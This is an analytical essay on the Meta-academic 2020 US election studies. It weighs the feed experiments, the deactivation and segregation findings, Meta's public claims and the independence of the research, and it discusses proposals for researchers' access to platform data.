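In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation there, calls the study good science but warns against reading too much into it. His first objection is that the study could count only sources that fact-checkers had caught. Meta's partners published roughly 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020. Software then matched their verdicts to other posts, labelling about 180 million items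 over the year, but anything this process missed counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers caught.

This objection is strong against the claim that Facebook users rarely see misleading content. It is weaker against the experiment, because the treatment removed everything posted by sources that had repeatedly been caught sharing misinformation, including posts that nobody had checked. But the treatment did not remove misleading stories from sources with a clean record, and if those stories cause most of the harm, removing repeat offenders would probably achieve little.

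Meta can no longer repeat the intervention in the United States because it ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025. Without fact-checkers' ratings, it has no strikes to identify untrustworthy sources. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users add context to posts, but UTS reports that notes typically arrive after a post has gone viral. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to problematic content could rise considerably, and that their results offer limited guidance about the effects of such a rise. They tested a reduction in exposure from a level that enforcement had already lowered, and Meta's emergency election measures had lowered it further, including in the control group.

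### Whether the dose was too small

Rizoiu's other main objection is that the treatment was tiny. It removed about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. Political attitudes form over decades, so losing 1% of a feed for three months would be unlikely to change them.

Two other experiments in the project help test this. In one, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's feeds before the election and found no detectable effects on polarization, knowledge or turnout, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. But ads are also a small part of a feed, so the same objection applies.

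In the other experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest, the control group, $25 to do so for one week. During the five weeks when only the first group was paid to stay off the platform, its daily use was about 83% lower than the control group's.

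Deactivation reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.090 for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not detectably change. People who deactivated Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, which supports the finding that people without reshares learned less news. They may also have become slightly less likely to believe misinformation and to vote for Trump, but neither result passed the preregistered threshold for significance.

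Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization only slightly, if at all. The estimated reduction was 0.031 s.d., which was not significant after adjustment, and the confidence interval runs from zero to a reduction of 0.062 s.d. Allcott and colleagues cite growth in affective polarization of 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978, so the reduction would offset at most about three years of growth. For issue polarization, they rule out effects larger than 0.04 s.d. in either direction. In an earlier study with two other economists, Allcott and Gentzkow found that deactivating Facebook before the 2018 midterms reduced issue polarization by 0.10 s.d. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions, or because the 2020 presidential campaign was so intense that people heard about politics everywhere.

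The deactivation results weaken the objection that the feed changes were too small to affect polarization. If five weeks with almost no Facebook barely changed how people felt about the other party, removing more posts from the feed for a few months probably wouldn't have changed those feelings much either. This inference is uncertain because people who leave Facebook lose its good and bad content together. Friendly contact with people from the other party might reduce polarization while hostile posts increase it, and deactivation would then show only the small net effect.

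The objection is more persuasive for false beliefs. Deactivation cut people off from both news and misinformation, and the knowledge results suggest that these two losses had opposite effects. An intervention that removed far more misinformation while keeping the news might improve people's beliefs, but none of these experiments tested one.

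## Meta's account of the findings and the study's independence

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's interpretation of the first four papers in a July 2023 announcement. He wrote that the experiments added to research showing little sign that "key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization", or that those features meaningfully affect political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. He also wrote that the results challenge the "now commonplace assertion" that the ability to reshare posts drives polarization. He conceded that questions about social media's political impact "are not fully settled".

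### Clegg's claims and the papers

Some of the study's findings supported Meta's account. None of the three experiments published that month found a detectable effect on affective polarization over three months, although the researchers had predicted that chronological feeds and feeds without reshares would reduce it. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, had also endorsed chronological feeds, according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023). Nyhan and colleagues write that their findings "challenge popular narratives blaming social media echo chambers" for the problems of American democracy, which is close to what Clegg wrote.

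Clegg's use of the word "alone" is odd, though, because the experiments measured what a feature added to polarization, not whether Facebook was the only cause. They compared people with and without the feature while cable news, the campaign and everything else stayed the same. If ranked feeds were responsible for a fifth of the hostility between the parties, that would be a serious charge against Facebook, but his statement would still be true.

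The papers support his claim about meaningful effects for affective polarization, over three months, in individuals whose own feeds changed. They don't support it for years of use or for changes to the whole platform. The claim is also too broad about behaviour, since Facebook users with a chronological feed engaged less with political posts. According to *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024), Meta said in 2024 that the deactivation experiment also showed little impact on key attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. But that experiment had found a clear drop in political participation, mostly online. Matthew Gentzkow, one of its leaders, said the team was "not ruling out the possibility" that the platforms contribute to polarization in other ways over time.

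Clegg's claim about the ability to reshare goes further than the experiment behind it, which tested the effect of seeing reshared posts. Facebook's other users could still reshare posts throughout the experiment.

Stroud and Tucker objected publicly. Stroud told the Wall Street Journal that "the conclusions of these papers don't support all of those statements" (excerpted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*). The two pointed to the papers' caveats about why such limited changes, made in the last months of a campaign, might not have shifted people's outlook. Clegg had quoted Michael Wagner, the project's rapporteur, to support his reading. But Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that some of Clegg's claims went beyond both these papers and the wider research. He also said that Meta had wanted to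 release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly.

*Science* overstated the findings in the other direction. It headlined its package of papers "Wired to Split" and refused a request from Meta and outside researchers to add a question mark. Meagan Phelan, who worked on the package, wrote to Meta that the findings suggest its algorithms are "an important part of what is keeping people divided". No experiment in the package showed that, and the closest thing to support was the fourth paper, on who saw which political news.

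### Whether anyone had blamed Facebook alone

Just Security's *The Meta Studies* calls Clegg's argument a straw man, because no serious analyst holds that Meta's platforms alone caused the rise in polarization. The article cites a 2020 essay in *Science* by 15 researchers, some of whom also worked on the Meta project, who wrote that companies like Facebook had been "intensifying political sectarianism". It also cites a 2021 review that described social media as "unlikely to be the main driver of polarization" but often "a key facilitator". Both positions are consistent with evidence that Facebook is not the sole cause.

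This criticism is mostly fair, but some public accusations were stronger than the academic ones. According to Platformer, Meta's worst critics believe its products played a leading role in polarizing the country. The experiments count somewhat against that view, especially against versions in which feed ranking causes most of the harm.

Hendrix and Barrett argue that Meta's leaked internal documents are far more compelling than the experiments. According to press reports they cite, executives often declined to adopt methods company researchers had found for reducing the spread of polarizing content and conspiracy theories, and an internal team concluded that Facebook had failed to prevent the "Stop the Steal" movement from using the platform to subvert the election. These documents are strong evidence of how Meta was managed and how one movement organized, but weaker evidence of whether the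 feed made ordinary users dislike the other party, which the experiments measured, so the documents and the experimental findings could both be right.

### Separate audiences for political news

The paper that fits Meta's account least well is *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues. They used aggregated data on 208 million American adults, according to Iyer, and followed about 640,000 political news links from 35,000 websites between September 2020 and February 2021. Each link had three audiences:

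- the potential audience, meaning everyone who could have seen it, given their friends, Pages and groups
- the exposed audience, who saw it in their feeds
- the engaged audience, who clicked on it, reacted, commented or reshared it

Comparing the first two audiences suggests what the ranking does, and comparing the second and third shows what users do with the posts they see.

González-Bailón and colleagues measured the separation between liberals and conservatives with a segregation index. The index is the conservative share of the audience for the news that the average conservative sees, minus the same share for the average liberal. If conservatives see news whose audience is 60% conservative, and liberals see news whose audience is 25% conservative, the index is 0.35. It would be 0 if both sides saw the same news and 1 if they had no news in common. For websites, the index for exposed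 audiences was around 0.35. González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was high and that it rose from potential to exposed to engaged audiences. News posted by Pages and in groups had more segregated audiences than news posted by friends.

Far more links had almost exclusively conservative audiences than almost exclusively liberal ones. Among the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics. Only a very low proportion of political links were rated false, so this doesn't mean that conservatives mostly saw false news. The 97% figure also depends on which stories the fact-checkers chose to examine.

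Clegg mentioned this paper in one sentence, attributing the segregation to "a complex interaction between algorithmic and social factors", then returned to the experiments. How much of the segregation the algorithm explains is disputed. Solomon Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) argues that the apparent effect of ranking comes from grouping links by website. Messing used to work at Facebook, where he co-wrote an earlier study of the same question.

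An extreme case illustrates his point. Suppose a newspaper publishes two columns, and 100 conservatives see one while 100 liberals see the other. The segregation index is 0 if we count by website, because the audience is perfectly mixed, but 1 if we count by story, because the audience is completely divided. Websites such as YouTube, which host content from both sides, create this problem on a large scale. González-Bailón and colleagues found much higher segregation overall when they counted individual links, but on average it was no higher among people who saw a link than among those who could have seen it. Ranking slightly increased segregation for links posted by users and Pages and decreased it for links posted in groups.

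Messing is probably right that story-level figures are the better measure, and González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that website-level figures understate segregation. That undermines the claim that ranking divided the audiences, and much of the case for "Wired to Split". But it doesn't clear Facebook's algorithms in general, because Facebook also recommends friends, Pages and groups, which helps determine who could have seen a link. A comparison that starts from the potential audience misses the effect of those recommendations. Messing makes this point too, and says Meta is wrong to use the research to exonerate itself.

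The paper cannot show that feeds changed anyone's views, however the dispute over ranking ends. It had no comparison group with a different feed, and people who already hold strong views choose like-minded Pages and groups. The like-minded-sources experiment is a better test of persuasion, and it found no detectable effect. Divided audiences may still matter, because people who never see the same news have fewer facts in common to argue about, and a false story can spread for longer when no reader is inclined to challenge it.

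### The terms of the collaboration

Clegg also wrote that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". The table sets out the arrangements as described by Facebook, the Center for Social Media and Politics, and Allcott and colleagues. The budget figure is from CJR.

| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Costs | Meta provided $20 million but did not pay the academics |
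| Raw data | Meta held it and did the first stage of processing, using code that the academics reviewed and approved |
| Questions and designs | The academics proposed and selected them; Meta could refuse only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds |
| Analysis plans and text | The academic lead authors had the final say |
| Publication | Meta could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but could not block them |

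"Intellectual independence" is a reasonable description of the rules on analysis and text, but the study did not have "operational independence", since Meta recruited the participants, altered their feeds and controlled the data. The grounds for refusal also left Meta some discretion, because outsiders have little way of checking whether a design is infeasible on Facebook's systems.

The table does not list all the protections. Meta executives outside the research team could originally see results only a few weeks before publication, which left them little time to react to bad news. The team later relaxed this rule because the papers were taking so long. Lead authors could then present unpublished results at conferences after a privacy review by Meta, and Meta's researchers could share them inside the company. Meta also released de-identified data through an archive at the University of Michigan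 (ICPSR, *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study*, 2023). Other researchers can use this data to check the analysis, but not the processing that turned Facebook's raw logs into a dataset.

The academics refused pay for this project, but six of them, including Stroud and Tucker, list research grants from Meta in the disclosures published with the advertising paper. Stroud also lists paid consulting for the company. Foundations and universities paid for research assistants and time away from teaching.

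### Wagner's verdict

Wagner had observed the project since June 2020. He sat in on about 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in all, and conducted 41 interviews with Meta staff and the outside academics. He also read emails, drafts, governing documents and the journals' reviews. In *Independence by permission*, published in *Science* alongside the first papers, he called the studies rigorous, carefully checked and ethical. But he concluded that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and universities, because the researchers were independent only where Meta allowed them to be.

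Wagner thinks such research should not depend entirely on the company for funding, but this project did. The academics protected their credibility by refusing any pay, but he doubts that this would work elsewhere. They could draw on their universities and other funders for research assistants and a public relations firm, while scholars in many other countries could not.

The academics did not have the raw data. Researchers who work with social media companies often become temporary employees to get access, but these academics declined because they wanted to avoid a financial tie. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but couldn't explore the data on their own computers as they normally would. Meta was also reluctant to let them study the text of posts closely, which Wagner attributes to worries about both privacy and public relations.

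Wagner's verdict on the academics' knowledge of how the platform works is mixed. They learned a great deal about what data Meta stores and how, but former employees told him that Meta's researchers, while truthful, were unlikely to volunteer anything they weren't asked about.

The academics leading one of the *Science* papers wanted data on connections between users, but Meta would not provide it for individual users. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they hadn't had the network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. When the academic pointed out that Meta had told them no, the researcher explained that another of the project's papers was using different kinds of network data. Wagner says he can't tell whether Meta's researchers had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. But he saw Meta's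 researchers readily offer suggestions about methods, with the academics making the final choice.

The academics were writing 17 papers and could not finish them all at once. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner gives the suspicious explanation, that Meta wanted the first headlines to suggest that its platforms needed no new regulation. He told Hendrix that there is also an innocent one, that experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them because they establish causes. The academics, who agreed to the order, had the same reasons to want the experiments first. The team could instead have started with a paper broadly describing what circulated on Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor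 who needed the paper for tenure.

It seems somewhat more likely that Meta's researchers had innocent reasons for the order they recommended. The first batch included the segregation paper, which a company seeking flattering headlines would have had good reason to delay. The later experiments on political ads and untrustworthy sources also found no detectable effect on polarization, so the first batch didn't give an unusually favorable picture of the experimental results. Still, Meta's researchers correctly guessed what the experiments would show, and the order they recommended suited the company.

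Wagner's other main example is that Meta did not let the team test new features. Some of the academics wanted to invent features that Facebook might adopt if they reduced polarization or improved the accuracy of people's beliefs. Meta's reason may have been practical, since new features take engineering work and the team had only about six months between its first meetings and the start of the experiments. A more suspicious explanation is that a successful feature would have put Meta under pressure to use it. The feed experiments mostly removed or reduced things that Facebook already had, so their null results provide little evidence about whether a feed designed to reduce hostility would work.

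None of this gives much reason to doubt the estimates themselves. Meta would have found it hard to hide an unwelcome result because the analysis plans were already on file and the academics controlled the text. The larger risk is in the questions nobody asked, since, as Wagner writes, "researchers don't know what they don't know" and companies have no clear incentive to tell them. The unreported emergency changes to the ranking show how this can affect even a careful experiment.

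### Proposals for independent access

Wagner wants researchers to have raw data and told Hendrix that the law should protect company researchers who speak openly about how their platforms work. He also told Times Higher Education that future projects need more time to prepare, because this team had been "building the plane while we are flying it". Tucker was more positive in the same article, saying the findings show how valuable it is for platforms to give outsiders data.

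Just Security argues that governments should require platforms to give researchers access to data, rather than leave the decision to companies. In 2023 it pointed to two bills in the US Congress, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, and to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which was already law. Article 40 of the EU act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers internal data for studying "systemic risks", such as harm to elections.

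Access to data would not remove the influence of money. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, compare the field with nutrition research, where one review found that most industry-sponsored studies of sugary drinks reported no effect on weight gain or diabetes, while nearly all independent studies found a link. They note that preregistration cannot correct for a company's influence over which questions researchers ask. They suggest having independent agencies collect money from platforms and decide which projects to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *The risks of industry influence in tech research*, would also make companies disclose their internal studies.

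In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger doubts that academic studies can guide regulation at all, because platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat the studies. He would require the companies to measure and disclose their own effects. That would be faster, but it again requires trusting a company's findings about itself, unless outsiders can audit the work.

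The access that Meta voluntarily gives researchers has shrunk since 2020. Hendrix and Barrett report that Meta told *Wired* it had no plans to allow similar research on the 2024 election. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders had used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Content Library, is open to fewer researchers, and a coalition of academics and civil society groups complained that it does less than CrowdTangle did.

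Legal access exists in the European Union but has worked poorly so far. Writing in February 2026, Heiss and Freiling report early findings that many platforms interpret the eligibility rules too narrowly and reject or delay applications without clear reasons. They add that other regions would need similar laws. Article 40 covers only data, so even if platforms complied fully, a researcher who wanted to change people's feeds from inside Facebook would still need Meta's permission. Researchers ran the experiments on X without the company's help, but they reached far fewer people and could change only what appeared on a participant's own screen.
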